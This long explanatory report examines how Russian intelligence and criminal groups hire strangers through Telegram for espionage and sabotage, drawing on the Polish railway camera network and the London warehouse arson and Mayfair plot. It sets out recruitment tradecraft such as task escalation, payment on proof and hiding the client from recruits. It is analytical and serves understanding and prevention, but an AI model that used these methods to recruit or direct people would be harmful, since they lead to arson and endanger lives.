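# How states and criminals recruit strangers online to carry out physical tasks

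## What disposable agents are and why states began hiring them online

A disposable agent is an untrained person whom an intelligence service hires for one task or a few, and whose arrest does the service little harm. The hiring usually happens online. Someone answers an advert or a message on an app such as Telegram, agrees a price with someone they will never meet, and then photographs a railway line, sprays graffiti, carries a parcel or sets fire to a building. Western governments attribute many such acts in Europe since 2022 to Russia, which denies involvement. Iran hires people in a similar way. Criminal groups do too, looking online for teenagers willing to commit violence and for money mules, who receive criminal money and pass it on through their own accounts or in cash.

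The term "disposable agent" is recent. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, says he first saw it used in connection with Russia in late 2024, and he wants it dropped. The term has spread, however. Germany launched a public campaign called "Don't Become a Disposable Agent" in September 2025, according to Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm. British officials tend to say "proxies" instead.

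The principal is the person or organisation that wants a task done and pays for it. In the Russian cases this is often the GRU, the country's military intelligence service. The recruit is the person who does the task, and the handler runs the online account that gives the recruit instructions. There may also be an intermediary, a recruit who finds, instructs or pays other recruits for the handler. An unwitting helper does part of a task without knowing what it is for, such as a driver who carries a parcel believing it is ordinary freight. Attribution means establishing who ordered an act, as distinct from who carried it out. These layers make attribution harder, because police can arrest everyone who was at the scene and still be unable to name the principal.

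### Trained agents and amateurs before 2022

Intelligence services have traditionally recruited agents slowly. A case officer, a professional on the service's staff, picks a candidate, looks into their work and private life, and may wait a long time before proposing anything. The agent is then trained, usually individually, to communicate secretly, explain being in an unusual place, and withstand questioning. The officer meets the agent, can watch for nerves or second thoughts, and has good reason to protect someone who took so much effort to recruit and train. Many case officers work from embassies under diplomatic cover, which gives them immunity, so the host country can do little except expel them.

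Soviet-bloc services planned sabotage along the same lines. Richterova (2024), in *The Long Shadow of Soviet Sabotage Doctrine?*, reconstructs the arrangement from Czechoslovak security files. A statute of April 1963 placed embassy officers with sabotage training at the top. They ran "illegals", officers living abroad under deep cover, who in turn ran networks of safe-house keepers, engineers or security guards with access to a site, and the "agents-saboteurs" who would do the damage. The planners wanted these saboteurs to be reliable, capable and courageous, with some knowledge of explosives or other means. They also expected embassy officers to be expelled in a crisis, in which case the illegals would take over. The services never carried out the plans.

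Soviet sabotage plans also included amateurs. *Lessons from History about Russian Sabotage* (Riehle, 2025) draws on Walter Krivitsky, who defected from Soviet intelligence in 1937 and described three levels of sabotage. Moscow brought some workers to the Soviet Union for training and sent them home to wait. Untrained sympathisers would make faulty goods or slow production wherever they worked. Mass sabotage was planned for wartime. The KGB, the Soviet security service, later used local contacts as intermediaries in today's sense. In 1963 it had its Baghdad station instruct a contact codenamed SLESAR to find people for an attack on a power plant, and a year later it gave an Armenian electrician in Syria a similar job against the oil industry.

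This history is hard to reconcile with the accounts that describe the sharpest change. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, contrasts the precision and highly trained operatives of the KGB era with a preference for numbers that became unmistakable in 2022, but the KGB's own files include many people with no training. KCSI's *A new era of Russian sabotage*, by intelligence scholars at King's College London, identifies a more convincing difference. The older saboteurs, skilled or not, were hired in person, and Moscow seems to have moved away from that since the invasion of Ukraine.

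### The expulsions and the turn to strangers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled more than 600 Russian embassy staff that year. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, judged over 400 of them to be spies, according to its *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). The BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5* reported that the total had passed 750 by October 2024. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reported that McCallum had since given a figure of 1,000 officials, though this may include expulsions outside Europe.

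Moscow could not simply replace its expelled spies. Britain had already expelled 23 Russian spies posing as diplomats in 2018, after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, and by late 2022 it had refused more than 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications on security grounds. Its allies have also turned away people they consider spies. Russian services were therefore "picking up what they can online", as McCallum said in a speech (MI5, 2025). They found people on social media, instructed them through encrypted apps and offered payment in cryptocurrency.

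Veterans of the Wagner group, the mercenary company of Yevgeny Prigozhin, did part of the recruiting. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023 after a failed mutiny. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* summarises what Western intelligence officials told the *Financial Times*. Wagner recruiters who had once signed up fighters in poor Russian regions were now assigned to find people in Europe who were short of money and willing to commit sabotage or violence, including criminals, migrants and the unemployed. Former staff of Prigozhin's "Troll Factory", which ran propaganda online, understood what such people read and how they talk. The officials called the Wagner veterans an effective, if crude, tool for the GRU. One early result was a warehouse fire in east London in March 2024.

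The people who took the jobs mostly match that description. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, finds that about 95 per cent of 172 known perpetrators had no formal affiliation to Russian intelligence. Money was the leading motive, and 44 of the 172 had criminal records. The largest group had roots in former Soviet states, most commonly Ukraine, and many of these people were refugees, in debt or out of work. The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the share of amateurs, because it excludes professionals who were never identified.

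The claim that the expulsions of Russian intelligence officers led Moscow to hire strangers comes largely from Western security officials, who also regard the expulsions as a success. McCallum called them the most significant strategic blow to Russian intelligence in recent European history. The timing fits, and the scholars at KCSI accept the link but give equal weight to better communications technology. Riehle points instead to Soviet doctrine, which reserved physical sabotage for the "special period" of high tension just before open war. He reads the present campaign as a sign that Moscow believes it has reached that point with NATO. The two accounts are compatible, because a shortage of officers can explain why Moscow uses strangers for sabotage, while Riehle's reading could explain why it chose sabotage in the first place.

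### The principal's problem

Hiring a stranger creates what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but the two know and want different things. Homeowners face this problem with builders, and shareholders face it with managers, but they can use interviews, references, inspections and courts. A handler who recruits through a messaging account has almost none of these safeguards.

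Before striking a deal, handlers face a problem of hidden information in that they do not know whether a recruit is competent, sober, discreet or an undercover police officer. The advert makes this worse, because a few hundred euros for a serious crime will appeal most to people who are desperate, careless of risk or planning to take the money and do nothing. Handlers appear to do little initial screening. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* draws on a workshop that the London defence institute helped to convene in Warsaw in November 2025, where participants described posing as applicants on Telegram. The recruiters asked for a copy of a passport or some basic personal details, verified nothing, and then offered a list of tasks to choose from, so an undercover officer could have got that far.

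Once the two have agreed, the difficulty becomes hidden action, because the handler is in another country and cannot watch the recruit. A recruit may lose their nerve, burn the wrong building, send footage of a fire someone else set, or pass the job to a friend.

Neither party can take the other to court, either. A recruit who is paid in advance can vanish with the money, but one who is paid afterwards bears all the risk that the handler will vanish. In a single deal between strangers each side gains by cheating, so a recruit who thought it through would refuse. Handlers do seem to cheat. Several of the workshop participants told RUSI that the people who carry out attacks often do not receive the promised sum, and McCallum warned would-be proxies that their paymasters might "ghost" them on payday. In ordinary trade, the prospect of further deals keeps both parties honest, but a principal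 who treats recruits as disposable removes that incentive. People still accept the offers, perhaps because newcomers rarely learn how their predecessors fared. Some of the participants wanted awareness campaigns to publicise how recruits are treated.

Principals have several partial remedies, the simplest of which is to start small. ICCT finds that recruits often began with simple jobs for very little money and that both the assignments and the pay then grew, in some cases to major arson or explosives attacks. This task escalation substitutes for an interview, because a recruit who completes a trivial job has shown some reliability, and the principal loses little money if the recruit fails. The prospect of better-paid work also restores some of the incentive that repeat business provides. However, escalation takes time, and each extra task gives the police another chance to notice.

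Payment on proof deals with hidden action by requiring the recruit to supply a film, photograph or news report of the completed task before the handler pays. Some offers put the price on the footage itself. ICCT reports that Russian-backed Telegram channels posing as British right-wing extremists advertised £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. A film can show that something burned, but it is a poor guide to whether the right goods were inside. It also does nothing to protect the recruit, who has already done the work and must still trust the handler to pay.

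An intermediary can judge people whom the handler cannot see. In the ICCT data, friends played a crucial part in recruiting the younger perpetrators, and roughly 90 per cent of all perpetrators acted with at least one other person, which is hard to reconcile with the image of a lone stranger recruited by telephone. Intermediaries also put distance between the state and the act. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’* lists civilian or criminal intermediaries, remote direction and deliberate ambiguity among the method's basic elements. But intermediaries are recruits too, and are just as able to pocket the money, choose badly or talk to detectives.

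Recruiters may also deceive people about the purpose of a task by concealing the client, the act or both. The three young men who set the London warehouse alight knew that they were committing arson but not that they were working for Russia, according to the British investigation described in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Other recruits believed that they were playing a game, because recruiters had presented collecting information or delivering an item as a challenge. In one case in the ICCT update, after an arson attempt had failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and pretended that people of colour lived in the house. A false story makes more people willing to take part and limits what they can later tell the police. But recruits who do not know what the job is meant to achieve cannot use their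 judgement when something goes wrong.

A principal can also tolerate poor work and commission more jobs. Payments mostly run from a few hundred to a few thousand euros, and participants in the RUSI workshop stressed that even a failed attack can spread fear, tie up police and reveal how quickly the authorities respond. Careful selection matters less when failure still has some value. In October 2024, however, McCallum said that the turn to proxies had made Russian operations less professional and easier to disrupt, according to Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK*.

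Riehle objects to the word "disposable", arguing that Soviet services never recruited people in order to discard them and that Russian services don't now. They train low-level recruits, give them harder assignments as they succeed and accept that some will fail, but an arrest still wastes effort and alerts the other side. Riehle considers the label dangerous because it draws attention to the people who get caught and away from those who are quietly advancing. The pattern of escalating tasks suggests that handlers do hope recruits will advance, but the unpaid fees and thin vetting suggest that they invest little in any one person at the start. "Disposable" therefore describes fairly well how little the principal loses when a recruit is arrested, but it is a less reliable guide to what the principal intended.

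### What messaging apps add

Riehle also considers the technology incidental, because Cold War services directed people remotely in hostile territory too, using radio where their successors use Telegram. The comparison works for giving instructions but not for recruitment, since a messaging app lets recruiters hire people they never meet. Riehle's own examples include Japanese prisoners of war whom Soviet officers met and recruited in captivity, trained ideologically and sent home, where they at first reported by radio.

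Telegram combines public outreach and private messaging, which once needed separate arrangements. A public channel can carry an advert, or political content that draws a sympathetic audience, to thousands of readers at almost no cost. Anyone interested can then move to a private chat with the handler, and both steps work across borders. Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo that Moscow now relies more on collaborators whom it recruits "blindly" through social media. Telegram accounts for the vast majority of this online recruitment, according to ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence think tank, though participants in the RUSI workshop also named Viber, Instagram and gaming communities on Twitch. According to KCSI, recruiting online lets handlers spend less time and money on finding and training each person, draw on a wider pool, and run more operations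 at once.

None of this puts the handler at the scene, but some of the best-known incidents may have involved more than online contact. ICCT found that Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory were commonly approached by someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU. Eleven Serbians arrested in September 2025 over provocations in France and Germany, including leaving pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris, had reportedly been trained in Serbia by a twelfth. Only the details of individual cases can show which tasks a principal can get done through messages and money alone, and which have also needed a trusted go-between, a skilled person, or an object that somebody had to make and deliver.

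## Cameras along Polish railways, 2023

The first large case came to light in Poland. On 16 March 2023 the defence minister, Mariusz Błaszczak, announced that the Internal Security Agency (ABW) had broken up a spy network. DW's *Poland says it breaks up Russian spy network* (2023) reported that its members had placed hidden cameras on important railway routes. More than 80 per cent of the military hardware delivered to Ukraine was then crossing Poland, according to *Russia recruited operatives online to target weapons crossing Poland*, a Washington Post investigation by Miller, Morris and Ilyushina (2023).

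According to ABW's *Kolejne zarzuty w sprawie działalności siatki szpiegowskiej, tzw. „kamerkowców”. Wydano list gończy* (2025), the agency arrested 16 people between March and August 2023 (12 Ukrainians, three Belarusians and a Russian), and the group had at least 30 members. The title uses the group's Polish nickname, roughly "the camera people". One member was an unemployed car mechanic, and another was a political scientist who delivered groceries. The Moscow Times' *Poland Finds 14 Foreigners Guilty of Spying for Russia* (2023) also lists lawyers, a teacher and a software engineer.

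Accounts differ on where the recruiting took place. Polish officials told Miller and colleagues about Russian-language adverts on Telegram channels read by refugees in Poland. According to the indictment, as summarised in The Insider's *Spies working for Russia disappear in Poland following release from custody* (2024), most members joined in Ukraine and then entered Poland as refugees. Recruiting may have happened in both countries, since recruits also brought in their friends.

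### From leaflets to derailment

The adverts appeared among job offers, housing tips and scams. In February 2022, Maksym L., a young Ukrainian working as a rental agent in Warsaw, answered one that promised money for drawing hashtags, according to NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* (2024), a joint investigation by Ukrainian, Polish and Baltic reporters. He was soon in contact with "Andriy", the handler who assigned the tasks and paid in cryptocurrency.

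The first jobs involved leaflets, posters and slogans attacking NATO, Polish support for Ukraine and the government in Warsaw. Officials told Miller and colleagues that this work spread propaganda and tested whether recruits would act against their host country. Recruits had to send photographs as proof, and those who did received more dangerous assignments. For a few dollars, the handler learned that a recruit was in Poland, could follow written instructions, would finish a job and was not put off by the leaflet's message.

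Next, a Ukrainian teenager at school in central Poland, who had first heard that the work was graffiti and leaflets, got $200 to buy video cameras and take them to Warsaw. Andriy told him they were for a new shop's security. The errand tested his honesty as well as his willingness, because he could have kept or sold the cameras. He also accepted a thin explanation, which suggested that he would not press for a better one.

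He handed the cameras to a stranger in a black hoodie, who turned out to be Maksym L. The two later travelled together to Rzeszów, in the south-east, and installed a camera near the airport, by then the main hub for Western military aid. Polish and American forces were guarding the area, so installing a camera there showed some nerve. It was also much harder to pass off as a prank or a protest than painting a slogan.

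The last group of tasks was violent. Prosecutors say Andriy wanted people to set fires, beat up Ukrainians and Belarusians living in Poland, and derail a train carrying military aid. The pay for most of the tasks is known from the indictment, as reported in PAP's *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case*, and from prosecutors' files described in Polskie Radio's *Poland says files show Russian-directed plot to derail Ukraine arms trains* (2025).

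| Task | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a leaflet | $5 | PAP |
| Hanging a poster | $12 | Miller and colleagues |
| Introducing a possible recruit | $20 | NGL.media |
| Buying cameras and taking them to Warsaw | $200 | NGL.media |
| Installing a camera | $300–400 | PAP |
| Setting a fire | $200–400 | Polskie Radio |
| Beating someone up | $400 | Polskie Radio |
| Derailing a train | $10,000 | PAP |

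Pay did not rise steadily with the danger. Setting a fire paid no more than placing a camera, although it was more likely to hurt someone. Only the derailment offered a sum that might change a recruit's life, and that figure is uncertain because ABW officials told Miller and colleagues in 2023 that the top jobs paid only several hundred dollars. A graffiti slogan usually paid about $7, but one recruit received $50 for each of seven pieces. *Russia's recruitment of immigrants to carry out spying and sabotage* (Lelonek, 2025) compares the usual rate with the Polish minimum wage of 30.50 zloty an hour, slightly more than $7.

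For some recruits, the small payments added up. Maksym L. received over 20,000 zloty (about $5,000), and the teenager who bought the cameras earned 19,000 zloty, according to Notes from Poland (2023). Neither had carried out an attack. They earned the money from repeated errands and, at least in part, from finding other recruits, which gave them a reason to stay that a single payment would not have.

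Miller and colleagues describe recruits going from flyers to ports and railways within weeks, although Maksym L. answered his advert about a year before investigators found the cameras. Many recruits never got that far. NGL.media estimates that the group completed at least 500 tasks, and TVN found that recruits had painted thousands of slogans, according to Notes from Poland, but investigators found only six cameras. Prosecutors also wrote that Andriy was looking both inside and outside the group for someone to derail a train, so he may not have had enough volunteers among the people he had already tested.

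### The people between Andriy and the recruits

Andriy reached some recruits through other people. He introduced Maksym L. to another young Ukrainian, Artem A., and the two worked together and recruited friends and acquaintances. The teenager who bought the cameras was recruited by a 16-year-old he met in a Telegram dating chat. The 16-year-old offered him $20 for each new contact, and he supplied about fifty. Prosecutors later listed the 16-year-old's nickname among the network's contacts, alongside Andriy's aliases, so to recruits an intermediary could look much like a handler.

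ABW described the network to Miller and colleagues as a "classic cell structure", with separate cells for tasks such as surveillance and logistics, each under a leader whom Russian intelligence trusted. Testimony obtained by NGL.media describes something more casual, with friends riding scooters together and one paying for the other's meals. Both descriptions can be true, since a handler abroad could assign roles by message but relied on people who knew each other to fill them. In this respect, the recruiting was less remote than the adverts suggest.

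### Why surveillance suits remote hiring

Surveillance takes little skill, but it requires someone on site, and a handler in another country cannot be there. The railway cameras were ordinary ones that sent their footage to online storage, so a recruit had little left to do once a camera was in place. Other members attached GPS transmitters to trains or watched ports and border crossings in person. Judge Mirosław Brzozowski, who sentenced the last two defendants, said the information was used to determine the type and amount of aid Ukraine was getting.

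This work produces footage that the handler can receive anywhere and inspect before paying. The footage is itself what the principal wanted to buy, whereas a film of a burning building is only evidence that a recruit did the job, so the handler has less need to trust the recruit. Poor work may also have some value, since a camera that misses half the trains still records the rest.

Surveillance is also easier to divide among people who know little about its purpose. One person can buy a camera, another can register a SIM card and a third can lend a bank account, and none of these acts looks alarming by itself. Maksym L.'s girlfriend saw cameras and SIM cards at home and thought he was going to sell them.

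A smaller case in Latvia shows how little ability the work can require. In 2022 a 21-year-old man who had been looking for marijuana on Telegram took a job painting graffiti outside a NATO cyber defence centre in Estonia. The same contact then had him photograph a Latvian military airfield for €400. He wrote his instructions on paper and dropped them near the base, where a local woman found them, but he had already sent the pictures. In Yaffa's *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe*, a Latvian security officer says the man's abilities were enough for this job.

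It is unclear how much the Polish footage helped Russia. Ben Hodges, a former commander of US Army forces in Europe, pointed out in 2023 that Russia had not destroyed a single train or convoy in 18 months of war. Miller and colleagues suggest that the surveillance may instead have helped Russia strike depots inside Ukraine. Officials there said they had several times found tracking devices in weapons stocks that came under attack. Nobody has publicly linked a particular strike to one of the Polish cameras.

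### Discovery and the attacks that never happened

A passer-by noticed a lens among the trees and shrubs beside a railway line and reported it, which led investigators to the network. Hundreds of Polish security personnel were already protecting the region's transport links, and Western drones and satellites were monitoring the area, but these measures had not exposed the group. Investigators combined data from the camera with phone records to establish who had been nearby when it was installed. Within days they had a suspect, who told them about other members.

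ABW had planned to keep watching the network to learn who was in charge, but gave up that plan after intercepting messages about derailing trains. According to an ABW investigator, at least two recruits had agreed to carry out the attack, and a time and place had been set. Small jobs had produced recruits who would agree to derail a train, which is much easier than actually derailing one. Officers found detailed instructions but not the devices the attackers would have needed, and could not tell whether the recruits had obtained them, so it is impossible to say whether the attack would have gone ahead. In November 2025 an explosion damaged the Warsaw–Lublin line, and Poland blamed two other recruits.

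The investigator also told Miller and colleagues that recruits had received orders for arson and an assassination. None of these attacks is known to have taken place. Notes from Poland's *Four foreigners convicted by Poland of spying for Russia seek asylum* (2025) lists arson among the group's activities, but in August 2023 ABW described the fires and beatings as plans, and the alleged organiser was later charged with inciting them.

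The cells protected the recruits poorly, as one camera led to 16 arrests. They protected the people giving the orders much better.

### The trials and what the recruits knew

Prosecutors indicted all 16 in November 2023 for espionage and for belonging to an organised criminal group. All of them pleaded guilty, according to *Indictment in spy network case* (2023) by Poland's Special Services Coordinator, but two later withdrew their pleas. On 19 December a court in Lublin sentenced the other 14 to between 13 months and six years in prison. In September 2024 it convicted the remaining two, sentencing Maksym L. to six years and Uladzislau P., a Belarusian, to two years and ten months. The court also imposed fines and confiscated what the recruits had earned.

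Because of the guilty pleas, most of the evidence was never tested in a contested trial. The convictions establish that the defendants spied for Russia as part of a group, but much of the detail about prices and planned attacks comes from prosecutors and the recruits' statements. The sentences were lighter than they might be today. Poland raised its penalties for espionage in August 2023, and an analyst told Meduza (2025) that even graffiti can now bring at least eight years in prison if it spreads disinformation for a foreign intelligence service.

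Money seems to have mattered far more to the recruits than loyalty to Russia. Judge Jarosław Kowalski said there was "no doubt that the defendants acted for financial gain", according to Euromaidan Press' *Polish court convicts 14 Ukrainians, Belarusians, Russians of spying for Russia*. NGL.media found no anti-Ukrainian views among the group, and one recruit's mother said he had fought for Ukraine in the east of the country and had always opposed Russia.

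It is harder to establish what the recruits knew about their employer, because defendants had good reason to claim ignorance. Some said at trial that they had not known at first what they were taking part in, which is plausible for leaflets or for cameras supposedly meant for a shop, but less so for a camera beside a military hub. Officials told Miller and colleagues that as the tasks grew more serious, even junior members realised they were probably working for Moscow. Some told themselves that the work was fairly harmless or that they needed the money, and they may have feared it was too late to back out. The father of Maria M., a Belarusian student, insisted that she was only a witness. ABW said that she understood the assignments and "did not find it disturbing", and the court sentenced her to 13 months. According to ABW, the last man arrested, a 39-year-old Belarusian, knew he could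 go to prison for the work.

The recruits did not know Andriy's real name. In the summer of 2023 Polish officials said the GRU was behind him, but PAP reported that the investigation concluded the group worked for the Fifth Service of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which also works abroad. In December 2025 prosecutors charged Mikhail Mirgorodsky, a 28-year-old Russian, with founding the group and directing it through Telegram. ABW says he trained as a mathematician, lives near Moscow and helped the FSB set up the cryptocurrency wallets used to pay for the tasks. It does not say whether he is Andriy. Notes from Poland's *Poland charges Russian with orchestrating sabotage network* (2025) reported that prosecutors had been unable to question him, and no court has tested the charges. Lets-learn.eu's *Poland issues warrant for alleged Russian spy* says he has reportedly never been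 to Poland.

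## Two arson cases in London, 2024 and 2025

Poland arrested its railway spies before they carried out any known attack, but recruits in London carried out arson attacks. In March 2024 a group of young men burned a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that sent supplies to Ukraine. In May 2025 a Ukrainian looking for work set fire to a car and two houses linked to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. In both cases the orders came through Telegram from someone the recruits never met, and a judge at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, set out the facts in detail at sentencing. Dylan Earl, who organised the Leyton fire, knew he was working for Russian interests and found other people to set it. Roman Lavrynovych, who set the later fires, did not know whose property he was attacking or what his client wanted.

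### From a Telegram channel to a warehouse in Leyton

Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers, had been a mouthpiece for the Wagner group since at least 2022. In 2023 and 2024 it published at least eight adverts inviting people in Europe to join the fight against Ukraine's Western supporters by writing to a user called "Privet Bot". Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb described the adverts in the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* of October 2025, but she did not say that Earl answered one. In June 2023 he joined AP Wagner Chat, a much smaller Russian-language Telegram group that had 47 other members at the time. He was soon in touch with Privet Bot and a second profile, Lucky Strike. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* describes the two names as belonging to a single account.

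Earl was 20 when the warehouse burned. He lived with his parents in Leicestershire, worked for his father and dealt in cocaine. Police found more than £20,000 in cash at his home and evidence of over £58,000 in cryptocurrency on his phone, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*, so he was much better off than most of the recruits in Poland. He asked for "missions" and told his handler that he could be "the best spy you have ever seen", according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. The handler told him to watch *The Americans*, a television drama about Soviet spies in Washington, and to use it as a "manual".

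Four days before the fire, Privet Bot asked Earl whether he could get into bank accounts holding money meant for Ukraine, or get hold of Russian money that Britain had frozen, and asked him to find people who were a "kindred spirit". Earl was also offering good money for intelligence to a man who claimed to be a serving British soldier. The warehouse fire was the first mission Earl completed. Two companies at the warehouse shipped goods to Ukraine, including terminals for the Starlink satellite internet service, and large lorries left once or twice a week with at least 1,500 parcels each. People also used the site to organise humanitarian aid.

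Earl did not go to Leyton himself. On 20 March he offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London who worked at Gatwick airport and wanted money for ketamine. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college who was off work with an injured leg. Earl then sent Mensah pictures of the location, and Mensah planned for three men and a car. He invited Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was effectively homeless. Asmena knew a driver through his mother. They were at the warehouse before midnight, so by the judge's dates the whole group formed in less than a day.

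Earl, a volunteer, recruited online for Privet Bot, which therefore did not have to find anyone in south London itself. From Reeves onwards, the recruiting ran through friends and neighbours. Earl's barrister argued that his client was hardly a sophisticated spy, since he "never left his bedroom" and never met the people he recruited. The judge called this "rather an old-fashioned view" and added that the case was not about dropping people behind enemy lines.

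### What each man knew

| Person and age at the time | Who brought him in | Did he know on the night who was behind the fire? | Total time in custody imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Wagner's accounts on Telegram | Yes | 17 years |
| Jake Reeves, 22 | Earl, online | No | 12 years |
| Nii Mensah, 21 | Reeves, a friend | No | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Mensah | No | 8 years 10 months |
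| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Mensah | No | 7 years |

Reeves told a probation officer that someone online had described the target as a "bad person". He did not know what the warehouse held or what a fire there might lead to. Prosecutors accepted that he, Mensah, Rose and Asmena learned the purpose only afterwards. Asmena testified that when the others filled a jerry can on the way, he thought they were planning to steal a car, The Independent reported. The jury did not believe him, but it acquitted the driver, Paul English, 61.

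Because Earl hid the client, he did not have to find four people willing to help Russia, but the secrecy may not have been essential. After Reeves learned who was behind Earl's requests, he boasted about it to a friend and said the jobs could lead to a prosecution for terrorism. He still looked for people to do the next one. Mensah was also willing to consider more work after he learned the background.

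### The film and the fee

Rose splashed petrol around the outside of the building and lit it while Mensah filmed on his phone and streamed it live to Earl. The judge said Mensah used Telegram, while prosecutors told the jury it was FaceTime, according to the BBC's *Men 'livestreamed' Russia-linked arson plot, court hears*. A lorry driver who was settling down for the night beside the warehouse kept trying to put the fire out. There were flats above an office block five metres from the wall. Sixty firefighters attended with eight engines, and nobody was hurt. The companies lost nearly £200,000, and repairs and insurance costs brought the total to about £1.3 million.

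The live stream gave Earl better proof than a film sent later would have, because he could see for himself which building was burning and that his own recruits had lit it. Twenty minutes after the fire started, Mensah messaged him to confirm that both units were alight. Mensah then watched the news reports appear online and quickly began asking to be paid.

He is not known to have received any. The Central Criminal Court heard that Earl's principals criticised the men for carrying out the arson clumsily, and they apparently refused to pay the full fee. The BBC reported that Earl was supposed to receive £9,000 but got less because he had gone ahead early without his handler's approval. Both explanations may be true. Privet Bot later told Earl that it had to approve the next fire properly and wanted to know the place and time in advance. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000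 in cryptocurrency, roughly half of what the BBC says he was promised.

The sums promised further down the chain are inconsistent. Reeves said he was to get £8,000 for arranging the fire, but Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, more than twice Earl's whole fee. One of them may have given the probation service a false figure, or someone may have promised money he never expected to pay. Earl told Reeves that the job had not met Wagner's standards and that he would not be paid. Reeves could not check this, because only Earl was in contact with the client. Some cash may have reached the men in the car, though Asmena denied in court that he had already been paid and had given the driver £250.

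### The plot in Mayfair

The relationship continued after the dispute over money. The day after the fire, Earl told another contact about a warehouse in the Czech Republic that his principals wanted burned for "35 thousand". He was also given two targets in Mayfair, London: the restaurant Hide and the wine shop Hedonism. Their owner, Yevgeny Chichvarkin, is an exiled Russian businessman who has publicly criticised President Putin and the war. Earl commissioned someone to film both premises and talked of kidnapping Chichvarkin so that he could be "exiled to Russia to face prison".

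The pay on offer was now much higher and the terms were stricter. Reeves asked Mensah whether he knew anyone who would set off an explosion for £20,000 to £30,000. Earl agreed a price of £25,000 with Ashton Evans, a 19-year-old in south Wales who had been buying cocaine from him. Earl said that a fire would do instead of an explosion, but that Evans would get no more than a quarter of the money if the building did not burn down completely. The principals, or Earl, had apparently learned from the Leyton fire to tie payment to the amount of damage.

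Earl also lacked the people he needed for the new job, so he asked Evans to put him in touch with the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, or with the Kinahans, an international crime family. Evans said he had no IRA contact but would speak to someone about the Kinahans. Both men wrote that they did not want anyone to get hurt, although Earl acknowledged that there were homes above the wine shop.

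Earl's helpers may not have been committed to the plan. Evans told police that he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some poor-quality drugs. Reeves said something similar, and the judge sentenced him on the basis that he may have hoped to persuade or trick Earl into paying what he was owed for Leyton. She still concluded that the Mayfair attack would very likely have happened if police had not intervened, because Earl had a target and good reconnaissance and had seen how fast such a plan could come together. Her conclusion is easier to accept for another fire than for a bombing or a kidnapping, since Earl was still looking for someone able to carry out either of those.

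Local detectives at first investigated the Leyton fire as an ordinary case. Counter-terrorism officers took over after learning that another warehouse belonging to the same Ukrainian company had burned in Madrid ten days later. They arrested Earl in a car park on 10 April 2024, three weeks after the Leyton fire, and found his conversations with the Wagner accounts on his phone. They arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, Evans in May, and Rose and Asmena in August. Evans received nine years in custody for drug dealing and for failing to tell the authorities about the Mayfair plot. The jury cleared him of a similar charge over Leyton.

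### A terrorist connection without a terrorist purpose

Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023, which came into force at the end of that year. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*, prosecutors can use the law against third parties who do not work directly for a hostile state. They used it here for what the two men knowingly did in the Mayfair plot. Earl admitted preparing acts of serious violence on behalf of a foreign power, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and Reeves admitted agreeing to accept money from a foreign intelligence service, which carries up to ten years. For the warehouse fire, all five men faced the much older charge of aggravated arson, which means setting a fire with intent to endanger life or, as in this case, being reckless about whether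 life would be endangered.

The Act also affected sentencing for the warehouse fire by adding section 69A to the Sentencing Act 2020. That section requires a court to treat an ordinary crime as more serious if the offender committed it for a foreign power and knew, or ought to have known, that they were doing so. Earl met that test, but nobody suggested that the other four did.

Prosecutors therefore relied on section 69, which makes an offence more serious if it has a "terrorist connection". An offence has one if it is an act of terrorism, takes place in the course of one, or is committed for the purposes of terrorism. The prosecution argued that the Leyton fire was an act of terrorism, whatever the men at the scene believed, because it caused serious damage to property and the people who ordered it wanted to intimidate supporters of Ukraine and advance a political cause.

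Mr Blaxland KC, who represented Reeves, agreed that the arson had a terrorist connection but said the connection should count only against Earl. He argued that "absent purpose there is no terrorism", so prosecutors would have to prove a terrorist purpose for each participant. He said it would be unfair to let Earl's knowledge make the others more blameworthy when everyone accepted that they had known nothing. Counsel for the three younger men adopted the same argument.

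The judge rejected it. She asked the court to imagine a burglar hired to steal a locked case from a cloakroom. If the case contains the attendant's lunch, the theft does little harm. If it contains medicine for someone who is gravely ill, the offence is much worse, even though the burglar didn't know what was inside. She reasoned that by agreeing to steal the case for money, he accepted responsibility for whatever it contained. Her second example was a gang that kidnaps a man for money and learns only later that the client forced the victim to wear a suicide vest at an election rally.

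She also compared the wording of the two sections. Parliament had expressly required knowledge for the foreign power test in section 69A, but not in section 69. Blaxland replied that Parliament had to spell out knowledge in section 69A because purpose is not an ingredient of National Security Act offences. The judge pointed out that section 69A does not apply to offences under that Act, so this could not explain the difference.

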